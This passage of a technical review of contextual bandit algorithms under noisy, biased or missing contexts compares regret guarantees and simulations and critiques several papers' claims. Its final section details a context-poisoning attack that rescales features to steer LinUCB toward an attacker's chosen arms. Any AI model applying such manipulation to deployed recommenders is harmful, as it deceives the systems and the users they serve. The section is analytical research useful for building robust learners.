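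In the paper's synthetic simulation, where errors are normally distributed, the condition fails far more often than even its weaker version allows. By direct calculation, applying the true weights to the noisy reading selects the wrong arm in about 9% of rounds when the error variance is 0.1, and in about 23% when it is 1. Over 50,000 rounds, the condition fails more than 4,000 and 11,000 times, respectively. The simulation therefore tests whether MEB is useful when its regret guarantee does not apply.

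### Results on synthetic data

In this simulation, the five features have mean 1 and variance 1, and the reward noise has variance 0.1. The table shows average regret per round over 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. Every algorithm and the true-context benchmark must play each of the two arms with probability at least 0.2. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the lowest average regret possible for a policy that sees only the noisy reading.

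| Error variance | Thompson sampling | LinUCB | Textbook correction | MEB | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 1.0 | 0.769 | 0.721 | 0.392 | 0.205 | 0.136 |
| 2.0 | 1.195 | 1.333 | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.191 |

MEB has the lowest regret of the four algorithms at every noise level. But attenuation alone can't explain why the standard algorithms do so badly. When the error variance is 1, choosing arms by coin flip would give an average regret of about 0.59, lower than that of either LinUCB or Thompson sampling. Using uncorrected weights fitted to records from randomly chosen arms would give an average regret of only about 0.14, slightly less than the 0.15 from applying the true weights to the noisy readings.

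The more likely cause is a missing constant term. The features and errors are normal and the features average 1, so the best guess of each feature is halfway between its reading and 1. Given the readings, the expected reward is therefore

12.5 + ½θ₀ᵀx̃ for arm 0 and 13 + ½θ₁ᵀx̃ for arm 1

None of the algorithms has a constant term in its model, so least squares spreads the 12.5 or 13 over the slopes. The split depends on which readings led the learner to choose each arm. A small early preference can then distort the slopes in a way that reinforces the preference.

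If LinUCB had a constant feature for each arm, its model of the reward given the reading would be correct. Its average regret should then approach 0.136, which is lower than MEB's, and it would not need any correction or the error variance. The paper does not include this comparison.

The exact figures in the table also call for some caution. In the set-up described, average regret can be at most about 1.18, because the arms differ by 1.96 on average and the learner's probabilities differ from the benchmark's by at most 0.6. All the figures for LinUCB and Thompson sampling at an error variance of 2 exceed this limit, so the simulation must have differed from its description.

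### Results in the HeartSteps environment

The second simulation uses data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of an app that suggests physical activity up to five times a day. The learner decides whether to send a suggestion, and the reward is based on the number of steps in the next half hour. The only noisy feature is the participant's treatment burden, which rises with each suggestion and then fades. Because each choice affects later burden, the environment isn't strictly a contextual bandit. Guo and colleagues chose it partly to test MEB's robustness. The table again shows average regret, now over 2,500 rounds.

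| Reward noise variance | Error variance | Thompson sampling | LinUCB | Textbook correction | MEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.309 | 0.316 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.030 | 0.743 | 1.173 | 0.831 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.321 | 0.918 | 1.322 | 1.458 |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.585 | 2.415 | 1.436 | 1.577 |

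With little reward noise, both corrections reduce regret by more than two-thirds at the two higher error variances, and the importance weights make almost no difference. But according to the paper, the real trial had a reward noise variance of about 5, and at that level MEB never has the lowest regret. LinUCB does best at error variances of 0.1 and 1, and at 1 its regret is 0.918, compared with 1.458 for MEB. At an error variance of 2, the lowest regret is 1.345, from a version of LinUCB that Ding and colleagues designed to resist attacks.

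Reward noise is a better explanation for LinUCB's wins than the one Guo and colleagues give, because correcting an estimate also magnifies its random error. They say standard algorithms should do better when the context noise is negligible. That may be true at an error variance of 0.1, but at 1.0 the context noise was large enough that correction helped a great deal when rewards were less noisy.

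With one feature and equal variances for signal and error, the correction doubles both the estimated slope and its standard error. If θ is 0.3 and the reward noise variance is 5, the uncorrected slope after 250 records is too low by 0.15 on average, with a standard error of about 0.1. The corrected slope is right on average, but its standard error is about 0.2. Its mean squared error is smaller than that of the uncorrected slope only after about 330 records. Importance weights raise the standard error further.

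### When the uncorrected weights are the right ones

As with replaced contexts, the learner only needs to predict the reward from the reading it has. With normal features and errors, the expected reward for a single feature is

θ[(1 − k)μ + kx̃]

where μ is the average of the true feature and k is the reliability. If μ is 0 and k is 0.5, a reading of 2 means that the true feature is probably about 1, so the best prediction is θ. The attenuated slope, θ/2, gives exactly this prediction. The corrected slope gives 2θ because it treats the reading as exact.

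In the example with arms A and B, where only the first feature was noisy, readings of 1 and 1 mean that the first feature is probably about 0.5, so A's expected reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.7. The shrunken weights therefore correctly choose B. As long as the features and errors keep the same normal distributions, ordinary LinUCB with a constant term learns the right rule by itself.

MEB's guarantee applies under a different condition, that errors never change the apparent ranking of the arms. The true weights then pick the best arm even from a noisy reading, whereas least squares may not, as in the example with four contexts, where the expected reward is not a linear function of the readings. A more flexible model would also work in that example, because the readings take only eight values and each value identifies the true context. A learner that kept a separate average for each arm and reading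 would therefore find the best arm every time.

Click rewards raise a further problem because the probability of a click is rarely linear in the features. In *Beyond Second-Order Information*, Kim, Yun and Jang (2026) study a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The learner predicts each outcome and always sees the result, so this is not a bandit problem. As in the linear case, the true weights need not give the best predictions from noisy features. With squared loss, independent noise increases a given predictor's loss by an amount that depends only on the noise covariance. With logistic loss, two kinds of noise with the same variance can lead to different losses, and noise with a smaller variance can even do more harm. The only information MEB needs about the noise is its covariance, but in a logistic model the covariance isn't enough to determine how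 well the learner can predict.

Correction becomes more useful when conditions change. In the formula above, μ and k change with the population or the sensor, but θ does not. If the average of the true feature rises from 0 to 2 while k stays at 0.5, the right prediction changes from θx̃/2 to θ + θx̃/2, and a model fitted to the old records is off by θ in every round. A learner with the correct θ only has to update μ, which it can estimate from the readings alone.

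The same applies when the noise changes. Suppose a new sensor reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.1. The best slope then rises from 0.5θ to 0.91θ, but an ordinary learner has thousands of old records that support 0.5θ. *Online Linear Regression with Paid Stochastic Features* (2025) handles such changes by adding the new error covariance to the covariance of the old readings and subtracting the old error covariance. Here the old readings have a mean square of 2, which becomes 2 + 0.1 − 1 = 1.1. Dividing θ by 1.1 gives the right slope before the new sensor has produced any records. In that setting, too, the learner sees every outcome, so a bandit learner would also need the importance weights.

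### Estimating the true weights after the experiment

Researchers sometimes want the true weights for their own sake. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a health study in which a short survey measures how bad a participant feels. The researchers want to know how a person's actual mood affects whether they take their medication, but an attenuated estimate would describe how the survey score predicts it.

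Their estimator for noisy contexts is essentially the one in MEB, but they add a way to compute confidence intervals. These intervals are valid only if the probability of choosing each arm in a given context converges in the same way in every run of the experiment, after allowing for arms that the learner plays less and less often.

LinUCB can fail this test when its model is wrong. In a simulation by Guo and Xu, a single feature is −4 or 1 with equal probability. One arm has a mean reward of 1/2 and the other 1/12, regardless of the feature. LinUCB fits a linear model with no intercept to each arm, and plays each arm with a probability of at least 0.01.

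The estimated slope for the better arm depends on when the learner plays it. If the learner plays it mostly when the feature is 1, the slope is about 0.41, so the arm looks good at 1 and bad at −4. If the learner plays it mostly when the feature is −4, the slope is about −0.12, so the arm looks good at −4 and bad at 1. In either case, the learner keeps playing the arm mostly where it looks good, which reinforces the estimate. By this calculation, LinUCB ends up playing the worse arm in about half of all rounds, although the other arm is better in both contexts.

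In 2,500 runs of 10,000 rounds each, early chance events determined which of the two patterns LinUCB settled into. The weighted estimator still approached the right value, but its errors did not follow a normal distribution, so the usual confidence intervals were invalid. The missing constant causes the trouble in this example, but Guo and Xu also constructed problems with noisy contexts in which the weights oscillate or settle at different values.

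They prove that choices are more stable if small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in the probabilities of playing each arm. Boltzmann exploration, for example, plays each arm with probability proportional to e^(score/γ). With two arms whose scores differ by 0.2, it plays the higher-scoring arm with probability 55% when γ is 1 and 88% when γ is 0.1. A higher γ makes the data easier to analyse, but it also makes the learner play inferior arms more often. Context-free algorithms can be stable too, if their exploration doesn't fade too quickly.

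Guo and Xu tested the method on a simulation based on HeartSteps, again with noise only in the treatment burden. They estimated how the burden changes the effect of sending a suggestion, which shows whether people become used to the suggestions. After 10,000 rounds, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 94.6% to 95.1% of 2,000 runs, depending on which of four algorithms had collected the data. When the error variance rose from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage stayed close to 95% and the intervals widened.

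The theory predicts that all four algorithms are stable, so the test does not show how the intervals would perform on data from LinUCB. The simulation also drew each burden at random from the trial's records instead of letting it build up from earlier suggestions. It used 10,000 rounds, more than the 7,770 that the whole trial could have supplied (37 participants with five decisions a day for 42 days). The method needs the error variance, too. The 2025 version of *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* notes that this variance is often unknown and has to come from other data.

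## What does extra knowledge about the errors buy?

MEB, which corrects its estimates for random noise, requires only the covariance of the errors. A learner often has more information, which may include how true contexts vary across the population, the true context after each choice, or old records with no gaps. Most of this information helps the learner reach the same-information benchmark sooner but doesn't reveal the current context. Getting close to the true-context benchmark takes something stronger, such as features that determine one another or a better sensor.

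### From the error covariance to a best guess

In 2017, Yun and colleagues proposed NLinRel for a learner that knows the error covariance and faces the same error in every arm's features. In each round, NLinRel adds the product x̃x̃ᵀ for the chosen arm to a running sum and subtracts the error covariance, much like the textbook correction, which fails when the choice of arm depends on the errors. NLinRel avoids this problem by comparing arms only through the differences between their observed features, where the shared error cancels. The choice therefore doesn't depend on the current error, and the algorithm needs no importance weights.

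NLinRel estimates weights only in directions with plenty of evidence, where the corrected sum has an eigenvalue of at least t^α. It drops the arms that are clearly worse and picks at random among the rest. A higher α makes the estimates more reliable but leaves more directions unused. The regret bound has one term of order T^(3/2−α) and another of order T^((α+2)/3). They are equal at α = 5/8, which gives a rate of T^(7/8). Ignoring constants, this is about 178,000 after a million rounds (0.18 per round), whereas a rate of √T would give 1,000.

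When each arm has its own error, Yun and colleagues assume that the features and errors are normally distributed and measure regret against the best linear rule on the readings. A simple greedy algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3). In *Contextual Linear Bandits under Noisy Features*, members of the same group improved this to d√T by replacing the unseen features with their conditional expectation.

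Suppose the true features have mean ν and covariance Σₓ, and the errors have mean zero and covariance Σₑ. If both are normal, then

E[x | x̃] = ν + Σₓ(Σₓ + Σₑ)⁻¹(x̃ − ν)

The expected reward is then linear in the reading, with the attenuated weights as its slopes. OFUL with a constant term learns this rule without knowing ν, Σₓ or Σₑ, and has regret of order d√T against the same-information benchmark.

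The improvement from T^(7/8) to √T is partly due to a change of benchmark, because the older bound compares NLinRel with a policy that sees the true features.

Knowing the distributions is more useful when some readings are also missing. With 20 features, there are about a million possible patterns of missing readings, so a learner can't fit separate weights for each one. A learner that knows the distributions can instead replace each missing reading with its expected value and use one set of weights for every pattern.

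Suppose each arm has two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and each feature has a weight of 1. The readings have independent errors with variance 1. An arm's first reading is 1.5 and its second is missing. The two readings have variance 2 and covariance 0.8, so the best guess of the missing one is 0.8/2 × 1.5 = 0.6. The attenuated weights are both about 0.643, so the expected reward is 0.643 × (1.5 + 0.6) = 1.35.

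The 2023 algorithm is not given these means and covariances in advance. Its regret is of order d√T when there are many arms, probably because the learner sees readings for every arm and so can estimate the distributions quickly. The method assumes that readings are missing completely at random, so it would not suit a stress sensor that people tend to take off when they are stressed.

### Thompson sampling with a biased sensor

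Jose and Moothedath study a sensor with an unknown bias. Their model is

x̃ = x + γ + ε

where the bias γ is the same in every round and the error ε is normal with a known covariance. The learner also knows the distribution of true contexts. It needs this because the readings alone can't reveal the bias. If they average 2, either the sensor reads too high by 2 or the true average really is 2.

In each round, the algorithm uses past readings to estimate the bias, then estimates the true context from the current reading. Suppose the true feature and the algorithm's prior for the bias both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has variance 1. After 18 readings with an average of 2, the algorithm estimates the bias as 1.8. If the next reading is 3, subtracting the estimated bias leaves 1.2. About half the remaining variance is error, so the best estimate of the true feature is about 0.6.

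The algorithm then proceeds like ordinary Thompson sampling, but with the expected features in place of the true ones. If the reward depends on the square of the context, the learner uses the expected square, which is the square of the best guess plus the remaining variance. In the example, this is 0.36 + 0.525, or about 0.89.

If the reward is linear in the context, a learner without this knowledge can reach the same benchmark. It can run LinUCB with separate weights and a constant for each arm, since the constants absorb the bias. But with 40 arms and 5 features, it would have to learn 240 numbers, compared with 5 weights if the arms share them in a known way. Knowing the error distribution therefore speeds up learning but doesn't raise the reward the learner can eventually earn.

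Jose and Moothedath's regret bound of order d√T provides little evidence that their method works. The bound requires the prior variance of each weight to be at most dσ²/T, where σ² is the variance of the reward noise, so the weights must be closer to zero in longer runs. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and σ = 1, the variance can be at most 0.001, and the weight vector has a typical length of at most 0.1. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, the arms' expected rewards typically differ by no more than 0.2. A learner that always picks the worst arm then has regret of about 2,000 at most. Under this condition, every policy has regret of order d√T, including policies that never learn.

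The experiments are better evidence. In simulations with 40 arms, the algorithm's regret was close to that of Thompson sampling with a known bias. Jose and Moothedath also added noise to film ratings from MovieLens, and there the algorithm also beat Thompson sampling that treated the readings as exact. The simulations used squared features, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### When the true context arrives after the choice

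Sometimes the learner sees the true context after acting. For example, a cloud provider must assign computing capacity from a forecast, but can measure the actual workload when it arrives. The learner's records then contain the true contexts, which it can compare with past readings to find out what the errors look like.

Jose and Moothedath have a second algorithm for this case. In the sensor example, the difference between each reading and the true context is the bias plus one error with variance 1. Without the true contexts, the learner estimates the bias from readings with variance 2. After 18 rounds, the variance remaining in its estimate of the bias is 0.05 with the true contexts and 0.1 without them. The algorithm's regret bound is of order √T, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. The bound holds for prior variances up to σ², a limit that doesn't shrink as T grows, so unlike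 the first theorem, it shows that the algorithm learns.

Yang and Ren study a learner that also sees the true context afterwards but knows only the maximum size of the errors. One of their algorithms maximises the worst-case reward and the other minimises the worst-case regret.

Their simulation of datacenters illustrates the difference. The learner sends users' work to one of several datacenters, and the cost of a workload x at a given datacenter is

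px + x/(μ − x)

where p is the communication delay and μ is how fast the datacenter can process work. The second term rises steeply as x approaches μ. Suppose datacenter A is nearby and small, with p = 0.1 and μ = 10, while B is distant and large, with p = 0.45 and μ = 20. The workload will be either 4 or 8.

| Datacenter | Cost at workload 4 | Cost at workload 8 | Worst-case cost | Worst-case regret |
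|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.07 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 0.53 |
| B | 2.05 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 0.98 |

B has the lower worst-case cost, so a learner that maximises worst-case reward chooses B. But A costs much less when the workload is low and only slightly more when it is high, so a learner that minimises worst-case regret chooses A. A learner that knew the probability of a high workload could compare average costs, and would choose A unless that probability was above 65%.

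Because the learner doesn't know the reward function at the start, both algorithms use optimistic estimates, as LinUCB does. MaxMinUCB computes each arm's optimistic estimate for every context that might be the true one, then plays the arm whose lowest estimate is highest. MinWD computes how far each arm's estimate falls below the best arm's in each possible context, then plays the arm whose largest gap is smallest.

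MaxMinUCB's cumulative reward falls below the best guaranteed reward by at most order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its regret bound is much weaker, because the bound compares the best reward in the most favourable context with the guaranteed reward in the least favourable one. In the datacenter example, this difference is 4.27 − 1.07 = 3.20 per round, although always choosing B has a regret of at most 0.98.

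For MinWD, regret exceeds the smallest possible worst-case regret by at most order

T^(3/4) + T^(1−1/(2d))

where d is the combined number of context and arm features. With ten features, the second term is about 500,000 after a million rounds, or 0.5 per round. The bound also requires similar combinations of context and arm to recur regularly. MinWD needs these conditions because it has to estimate what the best arm would have earned in contexts that didn't occur. MaxMinUCB's guarantee depends only on estimates for the contexts and arms that did.

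In the simulation, Yang and Ren drew each forecast uniformly from the range around the true workload. They compared MaxMinUCB and MinWD with an algorithm that treated the forecast as exact. As intended, MaxMinUCB did best on worst-case reward and MinWD did best on worst-case regret. MinWD also did well on actual regret, but MaxMinUCB was not the best there. Because the errors were random, a learner could have found their distribution from past forecasts and planned for average costs. The simulation did not include such a learner, so it doesn't show whether planning for the worst case was worthwhile.

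### Filling gaps with a pretrained model

Complete past records can also help. A health app may record only step counts while it runs, but an earlier study may have recorded stress and sleep as well. PULSE-UCB, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses such records to train a model that predicts the full context from the features observed so far. In each round, it draws possible full contexts from the model, averages each arm's features over the draws, and runs OFUL on the averages.

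The regret bound has the usual term of order d√T and an added term that depends on the pretrained model. For each round, let D be half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, between the true distribution of the full context and the predicted one. No filled-in feature is then off by more than √D from its correct conditional average. If √D equals δ in every round, the added regret is of order

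d^(3/2) δT

With ten features and δ = 0.001, the added term is about 316 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,000 for the usual term. After a million rounds, the added term is about 31,600 and the usual one 10,000. This value of δ requires a very accurate model. For a normally distributed feature whose variance the model gets right, the predicted average can be off by only 0.002 standard deviations.

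The number of old records required depends on the relationship between the observed and missing features. For the added term to stay at order √T over 10,000 rounds, δ must be about 0.01, ignoring the factor for the number of features. If the relationship is linear with four coefficients, about 40,000 records are enough. If the only known constraint is that the missing feature changes at most in proportion to changes in the four observed ones, the learner needs about 10¹² records.

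Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that any algorithm needs a very large number of records in the worst case. In their construction, the reward of one arm depends on a missing feature whose average is an unknown function of the observed ones. When there are many more old records than rounds, regret is at least of order

T N^(−β/(2β + k)) + √(lT)

where N is the number of old records, k is the number of observed features that help predict the missing one, and l is the number of other observed features. The exponent β is at most 1, and a lower value allows the unknown function to be rougher. With fewer records than rounds, the proof gives a weaker lower bound, because a learner can also learn the function from its own rewards. PULSE-UCB doesn't do this, since its pretrained model stays fixed.

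The paper states its upper bound for the true-context benchmark, but the proof supports it only for the same-information benchmark. Suppose the missing feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of everything the learner sees. One arm's reward equals the feature and the other's equals its negative. A policy that sees the feature can earn 1 per round, while any other policy earns 0 on average. Expected regret against the true-context benchmark is therefore T, even if the pretrained model gives the exact distribution and δ is zero. The proof omits this loss because it treats the best arm as fixed given the observed features.

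PULSE-UCB also assumes that, given the observed features, past missing features and rewards provide no further information about the current missing features. If a participant's mood lasts for several days and the app never records it, yesterday's reward is a clue to today's mood. The part of the reward that depends on missing features is then correlated over time, and the usual confidence widths no longer hold.

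### How well the filled-in features work

In the paper's first simulation, PULSE-UCB had a regret of 11.9 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 11.1 for OFUL with the full context and 39.6 for OFUL without the missing feature. But the missing feature changes the rewards of both arms equally here, so it doesn't affect which arm is best, and a learner should be able to ignore it with little extra regret. OFUL's poor result without the feature probably comes from something else in its set-up.

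A second simulation is a better test because the missing feature changes the difference between the arms. The feature depends on the last 19 readings, so the pretrained model has to learn 20 coefficients, including a constant. The old records are separate series of 25 readings each.

| Number of series | Regret of PULSE-UCB |
|---|---|
| 1 | 252.1 |
| 2 | 150.3 |
| 3 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
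| 1,000 | 4.0 |

OFUL had a regret of 333.7 without the missing feature and 2.7 with the full context. Results improve rapidly between three and five series because each series contains only six points with a full history of 19 readings. Three series therefore provide 18 usable points for 20 coefficients, while five provide 30.

Yan and colleagues then hid each of the 20 inputs to the pretrained model at random in every round. They compared PULSE-UCB with the 2023 algorithm for noisy and missing features.

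| Share of inputs hidden | PULSE-UCB | 2023 algorithm | OFUL without the missing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.5 | 145.0 | 346.2 |
| 20% | 73.2 | 138.2 | 323.7 |
| 40% | 111.3 | 141.9 | 332.1 |
| 60% | 169.5 | 139.6 | 335.7 |
| 80% | 267.1 | 146.6 | 322.7 |

PULSE-UCB did better than the 2023 algorithm when up to 40% of the inputs were hidden, but worse at 60% and 80%. With nothing hidden, its regret was 46.5, much higher than the 4.0 it had with plenty of old records. The pretrained model in this test had learned from randomly masked inputs, which may have made it less accurate on complete ones. Even so, PULSE-UCB can handle changes in which features are observed, as long as enough of them are.

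Yan and colleagues also tested PULSE-UCB on about 187,000 records of adverts shown on the shopping site Taobao. They compressed the data to 32 features, hid 16 of them and used a fifth of the records for pretraining. PULSE-UCB did almost as well as OFUL did with all 32 features. The hidden features may have been easier to predict than, say, a person's stress level from step counts, because all 32 came from the same compression of the original data.

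A variant of PULSE-UCB can do better when the prediction errors are concentrated in a few rounds. Suppose that, out of 10,000 rounds, 100 have √D = 1 and the rest have √D = 0. The added term in the original bound is proportional to √(T ΣD) = 1,000, while the variant's is proportional to Σ√D = 100. But the learner has to know a limit on the total error in advance, and the variant has no such advantage if every round has the same error.

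### Features that determine one another

A learner can fill in missing features exactly if the observed ones determine them. Suppose every arm's feature vector is a multiple of (1, 2, 3). If the learner observes only a 4 in the second position, it can infer that the full vector is (2, 4, 6). It can compute the ratios from arms where it observed two or more features at once.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions* (Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain, 2026) studies a general version of this problem. Each of K arms has d features, and the learner sees each feature with probability p. The full feature vectors lie in an unknown m-dimensional subspace, so m numbers determine all d features. In the example above, m is 1. The observed features must be free of measurement error, and no small group of features may contain most of the information about the subspace.

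Their algorithm, TOFU-POV, first estimates how the features vary together. Each feature is visible with probability p, and each pair of different features with probability p², so the algorithm divides the average squares by p and the average products of different features by p². The main directions of the resulting covariance matrix give an estimate of the subspace, which the algorithm uses to fill in the missing features. It then runs OFUL with m features instead of d. It learns the subspace from every available arm, including those it doesn't play.

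TOFU-POV updates its estimate of the subspace only at the start of each phase, and each phase lasts about as long as all the rounds before it. After t rounds, the estimate's error is of order 1/√t, so the next phase, which lasts about t rounds, adds regret of order √t. Over all phases, this sums to order √T. If the learner instead estimated the subspace only once, after B rounds, its regret would be about B + T/√B, which is at least of order T^(2/3).

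Ignoring constants and logarithms, TOFU-POV has regret of order

κ²m/(p⁴K) + m√T + κm√T/(p²√K)

where κ is at least 1 and is larger when the arms hardly vary in some directions of the subspace. The first term is the cost of the initial period before the subspace estimate is usable. The second is the usual cost of learning m weights, and the third comes from errors in the filled-in features. With m = 3, K = 8, κ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the three terms are about 1, 300 and 170 when the learner sees 80% of the features. When it sees only 20%, they are about 230, 300 and 2,650. With 30 features and no gaps, ordinary OFUL has a bound of about 3,000, so even in the second case the gaps cost roughly as much as the smaller number of weights saves.

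This bound holds against the true-context benchmark, and PULSE-UCB cannot achieve such a bound in general. Once TOFU-POV has learned the subspace, the observed features determine the others exactly, whereas a pretrained model can only predict an average. Any measurement error in the observed features would make the others uncertain again.

Dasarathy and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They construct problems in which two ways of completing the features look identical until the learner sees a particular pair of features together, which happens at a rate of about Kp² per round. If rewards are too noisy to tell the two apart sooner, the learner is guessing for about 1/(Kp²) rounds. With 8 arms and p = 0.05, this is about 50 rounds. The added loss doesn't grow with T, while the third term in the upper bound grows like √T, so it is still unclear how much loss the gaps add.

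The two bounds also apply to different problems. The lower bound uses four features in a three-dimensional subspace and a p of at most 0.5, so the learner often sees too few features to determine the rest. The upper bound applies only when the learner sees enough features to avoid this.

In simulations with 30 features, a three-dimensional subspace and 400 rounds, Dasarathy and colleagues compared TOFU-POV with a form of OFUL that replaced missing features with zeros. OFUL was competitive when 80% of the features were observed, but TOFU-POV did much better when most were missing. A version of TOFU-POV that isn't given m in advance performed similarly when a moderate share of the features was missing.

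### Paying for better features

A learner can sometimes also reduce the errors by paying for a better sensor or a more detailed survey. *Online Linear Regression with Paid Stochastic Features* (2025) studies this option for prediction. In each round, the learner decides how much to pay, sees features whose noise level depends on the payment, and predicts a number. Its loss is the squared prediction error plus the payment.

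Suppose one feature has variance 1 and weight 1. If a sensor measures it with error variance s, the best linear prediction has an added squared error of s/(1 + s). A free sensor with s = 1 has a loss of 0.5. A sensor that costs 0.1 and has s = 0.25 has a total loss of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, while one that costs 0.3 and has s = 0.05 has a total loss of about 0.35. The learner should therefore buy the sensor that costs 0.1.

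If the learner knows how much noise remains after each possible payment, the best achievable regret against the best fixed combination of payment and linear predictor is of order √T. If it has to learn the noise levels, the best rate is T^(2/3). Both rates omit logarithmic factors. Knowing the noise levels helps because the learner can use records from one sensor to work out the best predictor for another.

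This last idea also works for bandits if the learner adds importance weights, but the regret rates for regression do not automatically apply, because the regression learner never has to explore.

Reducing the noise in a feature always reduces prediction error if the feature matters at all, but in a bandit a better reading raises the immediate reward only if it changes the choice of arm. In the example where the sign of the reading is wrong 40% of the time, a sensor that is wrong only 10% of the time raises the best reward from 0.04 to 0.16 per round, so it is worth up to 0.12 per round. But if one arm earned 0.5 more than the other in every context, the same sensor would be worth nothing once the learner knew which arm was better.

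### The guarantees compared

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. For MaxMinUCB and MinWD, it shows the extra loss compared with a learner that uses the same worst-case criterion but already knows the reward function.

| What the learner knows or sees | Algorithm | Regret | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error covariance; every arm has the same error | NLinRel | T^(7/8) | true context |
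| Features and errors are normal, with fixed distributions | OFUL with a constant | d√T | same information |
| Context distribution and error covariance, but not the bias | Thompson sampling with denoising | d√T, but only with a prior under which any policy achieves it | same information |
| The same, plus the true context afterwards | Thompson sampling with denoising | √T, ignoring the number of features | same information |
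| Maximum error, plus the true context afterwards | MaxMinUCB | √T | best worst-case reward |
| Maximum error, plus the true context afterwards | MinWD | T^(3/4) + T^(1−1/(2d)) | smallest worst-case regret |
| Complete old records | PULSE-UCB | d√T + d^(3/2) δT | same information |
| Exact features with random gaps, in an m-dimensional subspace | TOFU-POV | m√T + κm√T/(p²√K), after an initial period | true context |
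| Noise left by each payment (prediction only) | Regression with paid features | √T | best fixed payment and predictor |

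## What can an attacker achieve by altering only the context?

An attacker can make LinUCB choose the attacker's preferred arm in almost every round without changing the rewards, and may need to alter the context in only a small share of rounds. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) proved this under fairly strict conditions in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*.

In this setting, all arms share a context x, each arm has its own weights, and expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a set of target arms, such as a seller's own adverts. In each round, the attacker sees the true context and may replace it before the learner chooses an arm. The attack succeeds if the learner plays target arms in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and if the total size of the alterations grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Any regret for the learner is a by-product,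 and the learner would lose nothing if the target arms happened to be the best ones.

### Making good rewards look small

Whenever LinUCB is about to play a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies the whole context by a constant α greater than 1. The learner records the enlarged features with an unchanged reward, so it underestimates what each unit of a feature is worth. If every record of an arm has the features αx and the reward θᵀx, least squares returns the weights θ/α instead of θ.

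Suppose a single feature always equals 0.2. The non-target arm has a weight of 4 and earns 0.8, while the target arm has a weight of 2 and earns 0.4. With α = 5, the learner sees 1 instead of 0.2 whenever it is about to play the non-target arm. It still receives 0.8, so it estimates that arm's weight as 0.8 instead of 4. When it next sees the accurate value of 0.2, it predicts a reward of 0.16 for the non-target arm and 0.4 for the target, so it plays the target and earns 0.4 instead of 0.8.

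Altering the context does not reduce the learner's reward in that round. Multiplying the context by 5 also multiplies every arm's optimistic estimate by 5, so LinUCB chooses the same arm it would have chosen with the true context. All the loss comes in later rounds, when the context is accurate but the model is wrong. The data for the target arms also stay uncorrupted, because the attacker alters the context only when the learner is about to play another arm, and the alteration does not change that choice.

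LinUCB's optimism would normally lead it to try an undervalued arm again. But large features also shrink the confidence width for the non-target arm, which after many plays is about a fifth of what it would have been without them. Once the learner prefers the target arms, the attacker can mostly stop altering the context.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Let ν be a reward that at least one target arm is sure to reach in every context. The attacker sets α to 2/ν. Since no arm earns more than 1, every non-target arm eventually appears to earn at most about ν/2, which is less than the target's ν. Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, LinUCB then plays non-target arms at most about

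32K² (σ² d log T)³

times, leaving out some smaller terms, where K is the number of arms. The total size of the alterations is at most 2/ν times this number. Going from a million rounds to a billion multiplies log T by 1.5 and the bound by about 3.4, while the number of rounds grows a thousandfold.

But the constants are large. With 10 arms, 30 features, a noise variance of 0.01 and ν = 0.1, the full bound allows about 1.1 million plays of non-target arms in a run of a million rounds. The theorem therefore describes how the number of these plays grows in very long runs, and only experiments can show whether the attack works in shorter ones.

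The proof also assumes that the attacker can alter any round and predict which arm LinUCB will choose. Predicting the arm requires knowing the algorithm and the data it has learned from. The attacker must also know ν. Garcelon and colleagues consider this realistic in advertising, where a company can estimate click rates from its earlier campaigns and choose which of its adverts to promote.

The last condition is that every true context must have length at most νL/2, where L is the greatest length allowed, so that it stays within the limit after the attacker enlarges it. With ν = 0.1, true contexts can be at most 5% of the maximum length. The condition cannot hold if features and weights both have length at most 1, because a context of length ν/2 then gives a reward of at most ν/2, which contradicts the definition of ν. Ding and colleagues cite the attack as evidence that a corruption budget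 of order log T is enough to cause linear regret for LinUCB, but they use this scaling, so the theorem doesn't cover their setting.

### How often the attack worked

In their experiments, Garcelon and colleagues dropped the condition on length and capped the enlarged contexts at L. They used synthetic data with 10 arms, ratings of 40 jokes from the Jester dataset, and film ratings from MovieLens. The targets were a random 30% of the arms. Besides LinUCB and Thompson sampling, they attacked ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the highest estimated reward and occasionally a random one. The table shows how often each learner played a target arm over a million rounds, with and without the attack, averaged over 20 runs.

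| Learner | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.91% → 98.55% | 26.59% → 98.36% | 31.13% → 99.61% |
| ε-greedy | 25.70% → 89.71% | 25.85% → 99.85% | 31.78% → 99.92% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.20% → 30.93% | 26.10% → 97.26% | 33.24% → 98.82% |

The attack almost completely controlled LinUCB on all three datasets. It had little effect on Thompson sampling on the synthetic data, but on the other two datasets Thompson sampling did nearly as badly as LinUCB.

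Garcelon and colleagues suspect that the learner's random choices interfere with the attack. The attacker enlarges the context when it expects the learner to play a non-target arm, but the learner may randomly play a target arm instead. In the example with one feature, the learner would then record the target's reward of 0.4 next to a feature of 1, and the target's estimated weight would fall too. If this happens often enough, the attacker loses the contrast between the arms' estimated weights.

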